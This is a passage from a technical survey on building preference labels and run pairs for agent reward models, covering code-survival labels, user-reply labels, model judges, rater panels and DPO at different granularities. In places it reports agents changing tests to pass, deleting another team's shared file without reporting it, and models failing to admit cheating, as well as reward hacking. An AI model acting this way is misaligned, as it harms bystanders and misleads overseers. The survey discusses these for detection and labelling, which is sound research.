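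Merge labels have the advantage of covering more segments than survival labels, 6% compared with 4%, because they don't require the software to trace a particular commit to a particular segment.

### Which outcome gives better labels?

Wang and colleagues prefer code survival, partly because their best survival critic had an AUC of 0.69 on real segments, while the merge critic with the same added features had 0.58. But the critics predicted different targets, and some targets are easier to predict than others, so the comparison can't show which label is closer to what users want.

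AUCs are comparable between critics with the same target. Among the merge critics, the one that predicted only success reached 0.64, and adding behavioural features lowered this to 0.58. Among the survival critics, adding features helped only when the target was survival of all the code.

Both kinds of critic also scored the same benchmark runs, where success meant passing tests. The merge critics had an AUC of 0.64 and the survival critics 0.62, both with and without features. The survival critics did better in best-of-8 selection, at 63.6% against 57.1% without features and 73.8% against 72.1% with them, though the gap with features is only two or three of the 148 tasks. On this evidence, survival may be the better label when used alone, but the choice matters little once the critic also learns from behaviour.

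The two labels also give different success rates for the agent. About 75% of the test segments with a merge label count as successes, compared with about 54% of those with a survival label. Fewer segments have a survival label, so part of the difference may come from which segments are labeled.

Wang and colleagues found further support for survival when they used it to pick training examples for a coding model. Training on segments whose code had all survived raised the model's success rate from 46.6% to 50.4%, while training on an equal number of random segments gave 46.2%. But every segment in the survival group contained a traceable commit and many of the random ones did not, so the gain may come partly from choosing segments in which the agent finished a piece of code. A fairer control would pick random segments from those with a survival label.

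### Labels for every segment

To use the segments that had no outcome, Wang and colleagues created Critic Rubrics, a set of 24 features that a language model can label from the transcript alone. Language models proposed patterns that separated good conversations from bad ones, and experts merged and refined those patterns.

| Group | Features |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's behaviour (13) | Misunderstood the goal; ignored instructions; inspected existing material too little; failed to ask about unclear requirements; misused tools or setup; repeated a failed action at least three times; tested too little; debugged too little; left work incomplete; mishandled files; added unrequested features; took risky actions without approval; other problem |
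| The user's next message (9) | Overall sentiment; clarification or restatement; correction; change of direction; request to commit, push or merge; concern about speed or scope; frustration; request to remove or undo work; other concern |
| Infrastructure (2) | External failure; failure that the agent's earlier actions caused |

The labelling model, o3, is given a segment and the user's next message, if there is one. It is never given information about whether the code survived or the project merged it. If the user did not reply, o3 fills in a shorter form that omits the nine features about the user's message.

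The critic then learns to predict the features and the outcome together. At the OpenHands rates, about 40 of every 1,000 segments have a survival label, and the critic can learn about success directly from those. All 1,000 have feature labels, so the critic can learn from the other 960 what poor testing or a misunderstood request looks like. This helps if the same patterns predict the outcome.

On the benchmarks SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, runs with incomplete work had a success rate 21 percentage points lower than other runs. In real use, their success rate was one point higher. A request to remove or undo work was a better sign of failure there, as runs with such a request had a success rate 13 points lower.

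In real use, some bad behaviours were associated with better outcomes. Segments with risky, unapproved actions had a success rate 5 percentage points higher than others, and for segments with unrequested features it was 4 points higher. Labelling these behaviours doesn't make the critic penalise them, because its success score still predicts the outcome. A developer who wants to discourage risky actions has to subtract a penalty from the score or use risky actions as a separate label.

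The feature labels were also not checked against human judgement. The trained critic reproduced them with an average AUC of 0.78, but this measures how well it copies o3, including any mistakes. The critic's main advantage is speed, as it takes about 1 second per segment while o3 takes 17. At that rate, o3 would need about 710 hours to label the 150,290 training segments one after another.

### Approval and rejection in users' replies

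Users often react to the agent's work in their next message, without giving a rating. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. A language model then labelled 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's full response.

For each round, the model labels the user's message as approving of the assistant's previous work, rejecting it, or neutral. It has to quote the words that support its label, and it labels ambiguous messages neutral. "Start over" is an explicit rejection. An error message the user pastes without comment can be an implicit one.

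A separate field records whether the user was fair. If the assistant follows an instruction correctly and the user then complains about the result, the model labels the message as a rejection and the user's verdict as unreasonable. A developer can drop such messages or give them less weight. This prevents bad pairs in which the rejected work is exactly what the user asked for.

The model labelled 98.9% of users' verdicts as reasonable and about 0.8% of rejections as unfair. These figures may overstate how fair the users were, because the team removed the assistant's reasoning and long tool outputs before labelling, so the model often couldn't check whether a complaint was true.

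Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of user messages were neutral, 20.0% were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. Satisfied users usually moved on to their next request. Many approvals were of a plan rather than finished work. For example, "Do it" counts as approval of the plan the assistant has just proposed, but the code that follows may still be wrong.

Because there were so few approvals, the conversations produced only 9,253 pairs that contrast good and bad work, about one for every 14 conversations. The team could use far more of the data with Span-KTO, its method for training directly on approved and rejected parts without pairing them. With both methods, the labels reflect the standards of senior engineers at one company, who may notice different mistakes than a beginner would.

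### When a language model decides

A language model can judge any run that fits into its input, including runs without tests or a user's reply. But a judge that ranks models well may still be bad at picking the better run in a pair.

The Qwen Team had model judges score web pages against a checklist, then compared the scores with 15,698 head-to-head human votes. Eight models had built the pages for 671 tasks. Qwen3.6-Max's scores ranked the eight models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.905, where 1 is perfect, but matched only 34.2% of the individual votes. Qwen3.7-Plus had a lower rank correlation, 0.810, but matched 40.4% of the votes. Ties may explain some of the low agreement.

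The rankings can look so good because errors on single pages cancel out over hundreds of tasks. In preference data, every wrong verdict becomes a training example, so a developer choosing a judge should measure its agreement on pairs rather than its ranking of models. The voters also saw only the finished pages, not how the agents had worked, so they might notice a broken button but not a deleted test.

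Judges have better evidence when they can run the code. The Qwen Team had agents write whole programs from a description, asked other agents to inspect and score the results, and compared those scores with the results of each program's hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 put about 79% of pairs in the same order as the tests, counting ties as half right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 71%.

The evaluating agents made some unusual mistakes. Some read the code without running it. Others repaired the program before scoring it, relied on tests already in the project, or explained away failures. More detailed instructions raised the share of tasks on which Qwen-Plus picked the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

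A stricter cutoff on a judge's scores leaves far fewer examples. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 139 programs at least 8 out of 10, and their average test score was 0.615. It gave only 30 programs a 10, and their average was 0.721. The smaller set is cleaner, but it probably contains few of the acceptable but imperfect solutions that a reward model also has to score.

### Panels and disagreements

A panel of raters judges each pair and either takes the majority verdict or keeps only the pairs on which everyone agrees. Suppose each rater is right on 75% of pairs, their mistakes are independent, and each run takes 20 minutes to read, as the customer-service runs in *Counsel* did.

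| Rule | Pairs kept | Labels correct | Rater hours per kept pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rater | 100% | 75% | 0.7 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 84% | 2.0 |
| All three must agree | 44% | 96% | 4.6 |

The majority rule takes less rater time if the third rater reads only the pairs on which the first two disagree. They disagree 37.5% of the time, so the average falls to about 1.6 hours and the labels stay the same. Requiring all three raters to agree gives the cleanest labels but discards 56% of the pairs, and most of the remaining pairs will have an obvious winner.

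Language models make panels much cheaper, but several verdicts from one model are unlikely to be independent. When the Qwen Team increased the number of votes from three to five in its screening of tasks, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 75.0 to 78.4 on matching tests to requests but fell slightly on clarity, from 93.8 to 93.2. If the model is wrong about what a test checks, it may repeat the mistake when asked again. Judges from different model families are safer, although they can still share preferences, such as for long and confident closing messages.

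People can share biases too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction. They offer no measurements for this hypothesis, but agreement between raters would not rule it out. Suppose the better of two runs has a score advantage of 0.5 when raters are rested. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer it 62% of the time. If tired raters react against its long transcript and the difference becomes −1, they prefer it only 27% of the time. With equal numbers of rested and tired verdicts, the better run wins 45% of votes. Adding more raters under the same conditions would make a majority for the worse run more likely.

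A developer can test for this by sending some pairs to the same rater twice, once early in a shift and once late. Recording the time of each verdict and how long the rater had been working would also help, and takes little time compared with the two hours of reading each pair requires.

### Silent users, untestable work and unnoticed harm

The cheapest labels cover the narrowest range of work. Tests only work for tasks whose results software can check. The Qwen Team notes that researchers often rewrite tasks to suit automatic checks, drop those that don't fit, or check only part of the work. In the sessions that Shi and colleagues sampled, almost half the requests were not programming, and tests would miss much of that work. Code survival can't measure explaining a design or planning a migration either, because they produce no code. If a developer uses only tests and code survival, the reward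 model will have to extrapolate from coding runs to score this work.

Labels based on users' replies don't cover sessions where the user says nothing. Silence doesn't reliably indicate success or failure, so leaving the outcome of these sessions blank is safer. The rubric features can still describe what the agent did in them.

Some runs harm people who never see the conversation. In one Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, a user asks an agent to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting it. The run would pass a test that measures free space, and the user would have no reason to complain. A rater who read only the closing message would probably approve.

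Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a dependable remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes the models seem to have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

Public complaints give some idea of what users do notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeager behaviour and 17.2% as destructive actions, but only 1.2% as test tampering. Tampering could still be common, because a changed test is much harder to notice than a missing file. To catch harm like the deleted file, a developer can compare shared files and permissions before and after each run. If there is an unexplained change,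 a rater can read the run before it becomes the chosen one in a pair.

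## Pairing the runs

Once runs have labels, the developer has to decide which ones to compare. Eight runs of one task give 28 possible pairs, and the choice among them affects which tasks and mistakes appear most often in the reward model's training data.

### A basic procedure

1. Group runs that have the same request, starting files and limits on time or steps.
2. Drop broken records, such as runs that never started properly or have no reliable outcome.
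3. Choose pairs within each group.
4. Cap the number of pairs from each task.
5. Check the direction of each pair, so that the better run really is the chosen one.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers agents that operate desktops and web browsers, describes a strict version of the first two steps. Every attempt at a task gets its own sandbox with the same request, files, application state, checker and budget, so edits made in one attempt can't affect another. The software handles setup and checking errors separately instead of counting them as failures. NVIDIA's example code groups runs more loosely, by task ID or, if the ID is missing, by the text of the input. Without IDs, identical requests from two users in different projects could count as one task.

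Identical starting conditions still leave room for luck. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small agent in a simulated office where each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as an outage or an out-of-date record. About three quarters of runs met at least one fault. If an outage hits only one run in a pair, the label partly records the outage. Sakib's remedy is to draw one schedule of faults per task and use it for every run in the group. This reduces the variance of the difference between two rewards:

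different faults: Var(R₁ − R₂) = 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol)

same faults: Var(R₁ − R₂) = 2σ²_pol

Here σ²_env is the variance in reward that the fault schedule explains, and σ²_pol is the rest. If faults explain 40% of the variance, using the same faults in both runs cuts the variance of the difference in reward by 40%. In Sakib's reinforcement-learning experiment, shared faults raised final success by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three repeats, but the learning curve missed the target that Sakib had registered in advance. The method also needs a simulator, because real outages can't be scheduled.

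*Roller* (2026), a system for collecting agent runs, deals with transcripts that look fine but differ from what the model saw. The software around an agent may summarise a long history, remove old tool results, rewrite the system prompt or drop earlier reasoning. Suppose it removes a file's contents from the model's input at step 20, and the agent opens the file again at step 25. If the transcript still shows the contents, a rater would think the agent had repeated itself for no reason. Roller records the input and output of each model call and can split a run into windows in which the history only grows.

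*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) treats a run with an unknown reward as neither a pass nor a failure, and leaves the run's whole group out of the training update. For preference pairs, a developer can drop only that run and still compare the others. It helps to check which runs are dropped, because the longest ones may be the most likely to crash the checker.

Small details of the pairing code can also affect which runs are used for training. NVIDIA's code makes a pair only if a task has exactly two runs left after filtering, so a task with three produces no pair. If two rewards are equal, the code marks the second run in the file as chosen, and only the minimum gap of 0.1 keeps that pair out of the data. Lowering the gap to zero would turn every tie into an arbitrary preference. An optional step keeps the first 100 examples of each task type in file order, so sorting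 the file by date or model would change the training data.

### How many pairs each task yields

If a task has n runs and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success and one failure is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the two runs in a pair have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected number of success-failure pairs is therefore:

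n(n − 1)p(1 − p)

With eight runs per task, this gives:

| Success rate | Chance of both outcomes | Expected success-failure pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.2% | 14.0 |
| 30% or 70% | 94.2% | 11.8 |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 5.0 |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 0.55 |

Without a cap on pairs per task, a task with a 50% success rate yields about 25 times as many pairs as one with a 99% rate. If a dataset has equal numbers of both, 96% of the pairs come from the tasks with a 50% rate.

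A cap of one pair per task lowers that share only to 93%, because most of the easy tasks have no failure to pair. A task with a 99% success rate would need 69 runs for an even chance of at least one failure. The cap is more useful for preventing repetition. Without the cap, when one of a task's eight runs fails, the task yields seven pairs with the same rejected run, so any quirk of that run counts seven times.

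The few failures on easy tasks are also the least trustworthy. Suppose a checker wrongly fails 5% of correct runs. As Sakib calculates, a group of eight correct runs then has a 34% chance of appearing to contain both successes and failures. If the error rate is 10%, the chance is 57%. At the 5% error rate, 83% of recorded failures are correct runs on a task with a true success rate of 99%, compared with fewer than 5% on a task with a true success rate of 50%. A developer who has time to reread only some of the failures should start with those on the easiest tasks.

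In Wang and colleagues' OpenHands experiment, 148 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks (about 30%) had at least one success and one failure in eight runs. If both models had succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time on every task, the formula would predict such a mix on at least 57% of tasks. Many of the tasks must therefore have been easier or harder than that range.

The eight runs on each task came from two Claude models, four from each, so no single success rate applies to these tasks. If one model always solves a task and the other never does, the task yields 16 pairs, the most that eight runs can give, and the successful run in every pair comes from the same model. Pairing runs only within each model prevents this, but yields at most four pairs per model on each task.

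### Comparing two successful runs

Ranking successful runs against each other yields more pairs from easy tasks. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) compares agents with Diaz's return-paired preference, which favours the shorter of two successes. If this rule were used to build training data, eight runs of a task with a 99% success rate would give, on average, about 27 pairs of successes and 0.55 success-failure pairs, so about 98% of that task's pairs would reward speed rather than success. Capping the two kinds of pair separately would keep speed from dominating.

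Counting steps may also be the wrong way to measure efficiency. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, asked people to compare successful runs by Chinese-language agents that book rides. They drew pairs from each of 44 tasks in turn and deliberately included trade-offs, such as one agent using more tools while the other sent the user more messages. The annotators read full transcripts without seeing model names or counts. From 320 votes, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which each run has a cost:

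cost = a × extra tool calls + b × extra messages

"Extra" means more than a person needed for the same task. The fitted penalty for an extra message, b, was about twice the penalty for an extra tool call, a. Three extra tool calls were therefore penalized less than two extra messages, whereas a simple count of steps would penalize the tool calls more.

The fitted cost correctly predicted 78.7% of 80 votes about new tasks. Accuracy was 90.6% when the runs differed in messages, but no better than chance when they differed only in tool calls. The annotators also agreed least about those pairs. The number of tool calls doesn't show whether an extra call was wasted effort or a useful check.

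### Extremes and near misses

Developers often pair the highest-scoring run in a group, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring run, as the rejected one. The wide gap in scores makes the label more likely to be right, but the two runs may differ in almost every way. Applied to the verifier scores from the leap-year task, this rule would select A over C, but those runs differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

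A near-miss pair has a rejected run that is almost as good as the chosen one. In the pair A over B, both runs are short, pass the visible tests and end with a claim of success. The main difference is that the agent in B changed the test. The reward model learns something much more specific from this pair, but the developer needs hidden tests or a careful reader to label the pair correctly.

*CoME* (2026), which trains a phone agent, adjusts how it uses extremes to suit the outcomes in each group. The method samples several pieces of reasoning for one action. If only some lead to the correct action, it rejects a wrong one with the lowest reasoning score. If all do, it still makes a pair by rejecting one with poor intermediate steps.

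#### When more samples stop helping

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested DPO on four chat models, pairing the replies that a reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. When they increased the number of replies per prompt from 5 to 200, results fluctuated or declined instead of steadily improving.

They then tried other positions in the range of scores. For each prompt they took the highest and lowest replies, one near the mean, and others one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained 84 models across the 21 possible pairs of these seven positions. The best results generally came from rejecting a reply two standard deviations below the mean and choosing one at or near the top. For one Llama model, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18%, about three percentage points higher than the usual method of pairing the best reply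 with the worst. Pairing replies one and two standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.63%, which suggests that using only close pairs can hurt results.

Pairing the best reply with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, and Xiao and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting. As the number of samples grows, the worst reply becomes more extreme and is probably easier to reject for reasons that seldom matter.

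Xiao and colleagues' practical method uses the best of all the replies as the chosen one and the worst of five random replies as the rejected one. With this method, results generally improved as the number of replies grew to 200, although one model did slightly worse at 200 than at 100. The researchers describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a reply two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below. Avoiding the very worst reply may matter more than rejecting one at an exact distance below the mean.

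Xiao and colleagues tested only chat models. Nobody appears to have published the same test on agent runs, and the result may not carry over to them. Pass-or-fail labels don't identify intermediate runs, so a developer would need a verifier or a measure of progress to find them. The worst of many agent runs could also be a crash, which would teach a reward model even less than a bad chat reply. Few developers can afford to run every coding task 200 times, but they can easily try using a randomly chosen failure as the rejected run instead of the lowest-scoring one.

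#### Keeping mistakes that have become rare

As an agent improves, its new runs contain fewer of the mistakes it has learned to avoid. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a model on maths problems that required both a correct answer and a particular format. The share of its failures that had the right format rose from 16% before training to 96% afterwards. Pairs made only from the newer failures would contain few formatting mistakes, so a reward model trained on them would have little basis for recognising those mistakes if they returned.

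Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping such failures in the data when retraining a verifier. For agent runs, a developer could keep older pairs or create new near misses by editing good runs.

### When each task has only one run

Logs from deployed agents rarely contain two runs of the same task, because users seldom repeat a request. Even if a user asks the agent to try again, the second attempt starts with the changes and messages left by the first. Chen and colleagues note that retries and environment resets are often unavailable in deployment. Developers therefore need another way to get the second run in a pair.

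#### Replay

One option is to rebuild the starting state and run an agent on the recorded request again. This produces two complete runs, but only when a developer can rebuild that state. Shi and colleagues had to drop sessions that depended on private files or remote services. The user's later corrections also respond to the first run and may make no sense in the second.

The original run's label may not help compare it with a replay. If the label records that the run's code survived in a merged project, the replay has no matching result, because nobody reviewed or merged its code. The developer has to judge both runs by the same measure, such as new tests or a reader's verdict. If a newer model produces the replay, the comparison also mixes differences between the models with differences between the attempts.

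#### An alternative continuation

A developer can return to one step of a run and sample a different continuation instead of replaying the whole task. In the leap-year task, the developer could restore run B to the point just before the agent changed the test. If the agent now corrects the date rule, the new run and the original run B share everything up to that decision.

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built pairs this way from an agent doing chores in a simulated home. When the simulator's rules detect a hazard, such as reaching for an electrical outlet with wet hands, GPT-4o finds the step that caused it, if necessary, and writes a hint. The software restores the simulator to that step, and the agent tries again with the hint. The unsafe action becomes the rejected half of the pair and the new action becomes the chosen half, with the hint removed from the training example.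 A language model then checks that the new action fixes the hazard, advances the task and doesn't rely on facts found only in the hint.

The researchers trained the agent itself on 475 of these pairs and tested it on 32 other tasks:

| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | 1 |
| Pairs of separate whole runs | 21 | 0 |
| Copying the safe actions | 19 | 7 |
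| Copying, then training on the pairs | 19 | 9 |

Pairs of separate runs produced no safe completions, even when Lee and colleagues used only runs that completed the task. The alternative continuations worked much better, but copying the safe actions accounts for most of the gain. The last two rows differ by only two tasks, and the researchers also used these 32 tasks to choose which version of each model to report. On 138 variants with unfamiliar target objects, the gap was similarly small, at 46.9% against 43.4%. The experiment is good evidence for collecting safer alternatives, but weaker evidence that including the rejected action adds much. The researchers also didn't train a reward model.

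The method needs an environment that the developer can restore exactly. This is fairly easy for a folder of code but impossible once the agent has emailed a customer. The developer also has to find the right step, and the annotators for *LongRCA Bench* often disagreed about which step that was. Finally, an agent may produce the good action only with a hint. Lee and colleagues saw clear gains only after all their filtering, which suggests that many unfiltered alternatives were of little use.

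Researchers can sometimes pair web agents' runs without restoring an earlier state. *What Broke & Why* (2026) looks for separate attempts that reached the same page with the same goal. If one agent then sets a priority field to High, as the goal requires, and another sets it to Low, their two actions form a pair. The runs may still differ in ways the page doesn't show, for example if one agent changed a setting on an earlier page. Coding agents would seldom reach exactly the same state by chance, because their runs diverge so early.

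#### A small edit to a good run

The easiest substitute is to copy a good run and make one part worse. For example, a developer could change run A's closing message to claim that the agent had tested dates it never tried. The two runs would be almost the same length and differ only in honesty.

However, it is hard to edit actions convincingly. To turn A into B, the developer would have to change the agent's edit and every later tool result that depends on it. Editing only the agent's messages avoids this problem, but then the pairs can't show the agent taking a different action. The language model that writes the edits may also leave traces of its own style in the rejected runs.

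### Plan-RewardBench's recipe

Wang, Hu and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench from tasks and tool descriptions in an existing collection, Toucan. They ran agents on the tasks repeatedly with different models, instructions and sampling settings, then removed malformed runs and added edited ones.

| Source | Share of runs | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural runs | 70% | Agents attempt the tasks and make their own mistakes |
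| Perturbations | 22% | A language model makes a good run slightly worse |
| Rule-based failures | 8% | Fixed rules add a fault, such as a wrong budget or a repeated failed call |

In the small edits, the language model changes only text the user can see and keeps the recorded tool calls and results. It introduces one fault at a time, such as ignoring a changed requirement. The researchers discard edited runs that change the user's request, accidentally contradict the tool results, or reveal the answer through their length or format.

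The percentages are shares of runs, not of pairs. If each run appears once and all the edited runs are on the rejected side, 60% of the rejected runs are edited and none of the chosen runs are. A developer who reuses the recipe for training should check whether a reward model can distinguish edited runs from natural ones. One remedy is to make harmless edits to some chosen runs too.

#### Scoring and matching

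Language-model judges give each run three scores from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its final score. A case gets a further review if the scores differ by at least two points, the judges disagree about a critical fault, or candidate runs tie. The researchers discard cases that remain unclear.

In the benchmark's hard pairs, the two runs' scores differ by one point, and in its easy pairs they differ by two or more. The pairing is also meant to balance length and the share of text that comes from tools. A judge then compares the two runs directly, and a pair stays in the benchmark only if the judge's verdict agrees with the scores. This catches reversed pairs, but probably also removes some of the most informative near misses.

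The models that produced the runs did not judge them, but some were closely related to the judges. For example, GPT-5 wrote small edits, and GPT-5.1 was one of the judges. If the two models share a blind spot, it may not show up in either the scores or the final comparison.

The process needs many judge calls. If each of S tasks has N candidate runs, J judgements per run, P candidate pairs and K final checks per pair, the total is approximately:

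S × N × J + S × P × K

Judging ten runs on each of 100 tasks, three times per run, takes 3,000 calls. A final check on two pairs per task adds 200. The total is 3,200 calls for at most 200 pairs, or at least 16 calls per pair, not counting the extra reviews.

#### What the human check covered

Two people independently compared 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.86 for safety refusals, 0.81 for irrelevant or missing tools, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for planning. These figures don't measure how often people agreed with the benchmark's labels, which came from language models. A developer building a similar dataset should report both kinds of agreement.

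Wang, Hu and colleagues present the pairs as suitable for training but did not test this by training a reward model on them. Their experiments instead measure how well existing evaluators judge the pairs.

#### The length gap in safety pairs

Length control worked well in six of the seven splits, where the average lengths of chosen and rejected runs differ by at most 83 tokens. In the safety split, rejected runs average 2,233 tokens and chosen runs 1,219. Both figures include an average of 619 tokens of tool descriptions that both runs in a pair share. Without these, the averages are 1,614 and 600, so the rejected text is about 2.7 times as long.

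Part of this gap is natural, because refusing a harmful request usually takes fewer words than carrying it out. With only 51 pairs, a few very long runs could also skew the averages. Still, a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to prefer short runs instead of safe ones. To prevent this, a developer could compare runs of similar length or add pairs in which a long refusal that offers safe alternatives is preferred to a short harmful answer.

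## Training on whole runs, segments or single steps

A preference label can apply to a whole run, to the agent's response to one request, to a few steps or to a single action. Most runs contain both good and bad work, so this choice determines which parts of a transcript become more likely after training. Most experiments on this choice train the agent itself, but two of the methods also produce reward models that score single steps.

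### Whole runs

DPO scores a run by how much more likely the policy has become to produce it since training began. For a run with many steps, the score is a sum over the agent's actions:

r(run) = β × Σ ln(π(aₜ | hₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | hₜ))

Here hₜ is everything in the transcript before action aₜ, including earlier tool output. Each term is a sum over the action's tokens.

The sum has no terms for tool output. The probability of a run depends partly on what the tools return, but the tools respond to an action in the same way whichever model takes it, so this part cancels out of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Developers therefore mask the tool output, so the model still reads it but the loss excludes its tokens. Without the mask, much of the sum would measure how well the model predicts file contents and error messages.

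The label applies equally to every action in a run. Each update gives every action in the chosen run an upward push of β × q on its log-probability, and every action in the rejected run an equal downward push, where q is the probability the policy gives to the wrong order. At the start of training, q is 0.5, so each push is 0.05 when β = 0.1. Suppose the agent writes a good test for 29 February at step 20 of run C in the leap-year task. If run A is preferred to run C, that step gets the same downward push as the edits that broke the date code.

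If two runs begin with identical actions and observations, the training updates for those actions cancel exactly. This rarely helps much, because coding runs usually diverge almost immediately.

Over many pairs, training can still favor a useful kind of action if it is more common in chosen runs. But failing agents often keep trying for longer. Suppose the agent runs the tests twice in a typical chosen run and eight times in a typical rejected one. A thousand pairs then contain 2,000 upward pushes on running the tests and 8,000 downward ones, so the agent may learn to test less, even though testing did not cause the failures. If the developer instead selected rejected runs in which the agent also tested twice, the upward and downward pushes would roughly balance.

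Two early methods, both from 2024, train language-model agents on their own attempts. Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) applies DPO to pairs of successful and failed runs. Agent Q uses tree search to find pairs of better and worse actions at single steps, then trains the agent on them with a version of DPO.

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared ETO with plain imitation of expert runs on simulated household chores, online shopping and database queries. ETO raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model from 60.9 to 63.5. It was less dependable on the customer-service tasks in *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026). There, ETO raised the success rate of a two-billion-parameter model from 18.0% to 28.5%, but with a nine-billion-parameter model it averaged 20.9%, slightly below imitation, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points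 over three repeats.

### Comparing alternatives from the same point

If two continuations start from the same history, the preference label applies only to what happened after that point. Gao and colleagues' hierarchical preference learning combines comparisons of whole runs, segments and single steps. It needs expert runs, which they generated with GPT-4o, and an environment where the agent can continue from any point in one of those runs.

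The agent first learns to imitate the expert runs, then produces three kinds of rejected example:

- **Whole run:** the agent attempts the task from the start, and the attempt becomes the rejected run if it scores below the expert's.
- **Rest of the run:** the agent takes over at one step of the expert run and finishes the task.
- **Action group:** the agent takes over for a few steps, and the comparison covers only those steps and the same number of expert steps.

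An action group is meant to be a small sub-task, such as fetching an apple from the fridge. Its loss is the usual DPO loss, conditioned on the shared history c:

group loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(G_expert | c) / π_ref(G_expert | c)) − β ln(π(G_agent | c) / π_ref(G_agent | c)))

The full loss adds this term to the DPO losses for the other two kinds of pair and an imitation loss on the expert runs. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 67.3 on average, compared with 63.5 for ETO and 63.8 for an earlier method that compares the rest of the run from each step. Most of the improvement came from household chores, where the success rate in unfamiliar rooms was 84.1%, compared with about 78% for either older method. The gain in online shopping was at most two points.

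Part of this gain comes from the order in which the agent sees the pairs. Gao and colleagues measure the gap between two action groups by letting the agent finish the task five times after each group and comparing the average results. Training starts with short groups that have a large gap and adds longer groups and smaller gaps later. In a separate test, training on the same data without this order lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3. The gaps are rough estimates. If the agent succeeds about half the time, a success rate based on five attempts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the method will often assign a pair to the wrong difficulty level.

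Where the groups began and ended mattered less. When GPT-4o divided the runs into meaningful sub-tasks, the average score was about one point higher than with the better of two fixed-length rules, for both model sizes tested.

*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026) uses the agent's own statements to divide a run into phases. The agent must state its current explanation of the bug, and each new explanation starts a new phase. These statements added 9.8% to the text the agent wrote. With the statements deleted, a language model matched blocks of actions to the right explanation 49.5% of the time when the blocks followed the agent's phases, compared with 43.1% when they were of equal length and 20.8% by chance.

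Better boundaries did not clearly improve training. Wei trained a 27-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,551 pairs, each comparing two explanations that the agent could pursue next. The training changed none of the model's choices on 91 deliberately difficult test items. It corrected four choices on 60 items built in the same way as most of the training pairs, which could be chance (p = 0.125). Wei suggests varying the pairs next and keeping the boundaries the same, since 1,825 of the training pairs came from one generator.

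#### One action at a time

Chen and Yuille compare single actions. At each step of an expert run, the current policy proposes four actions without carrying them out. The software discards any it can't parse and any equivalent to the expert's action. The most probable remaining action becomes the rejected one, and the expert's action becomes the chosen one. The loss is again DPO, but β shrinks with the square root of the longer action's length, which keeps long actions from dominating.

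The method needs only expert runs. On the customer-service tasks, the nine-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 41.4% with this method, compared with 21.7% with imitation and 40.0% with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that needs fresh complete runs. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as an imitation step, compared with 13.6 times as long for GRPO.

The method skips a step if all four proposals match the expert's action, so it selects steps on which the agent and the expert disagree. A step on which the agent would differ from the expert 50% of the time has a 94% chance of being selected, compared with 34% if the agent would differ 10% of the time. The selection also changes during training, because the method draws new proposals from the updated policy in each of several rounds.

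This works best when each situation has one right action, such as looking up a particular customer's order. In coding, searching one file and searching the whole folder may be equally good next steps, but the method would still reject the agent's version. It also can't teach the agent to recover from situations the expert never got into, as Chen and Yuille acknowledge.

The chosen and rejected actions may also differ in format, so the model could learn how the expert writes a tool call rather than which tool it chooses. To prevent this, Chen and Yuille write both actions in the same format and vary that format during training. The two-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tool-use tasks with altered names and formats fell from 85.5% to 76.6% when training left out this and related variations.

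All these DPO losses depend only on the gap in likelihood between two options, which can grow even as both become less likely. Chen and Yuille therefore keep an imitation loss at half weight throughout preference training. Removing this loss lowered the same model's accuracy on the unaltered tasks from 90.9% to 72.5%. Skipping the imitation stage before preference training lowered accuracy to zero, because the software could no longer parse the model's actions.

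### Scores for single steps

Besides making preference pairs, developers can use step scores in reinforcement learning or to choose among possible actions while the agent works. The two main ways to get these scores without asking people to label steps are to infer them from rankings of whole runs and to measure them by trying many continuations.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, infer them. The current policy attempts each task eight times, and a checker or a judge separates good runs from bad ones. A second language model then learns from these pairs with the DPO loss for whole runs. The reward for one step is how much more likely the second model is than the policy to take that action:

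rₜ = β × ln(π_reward(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ))

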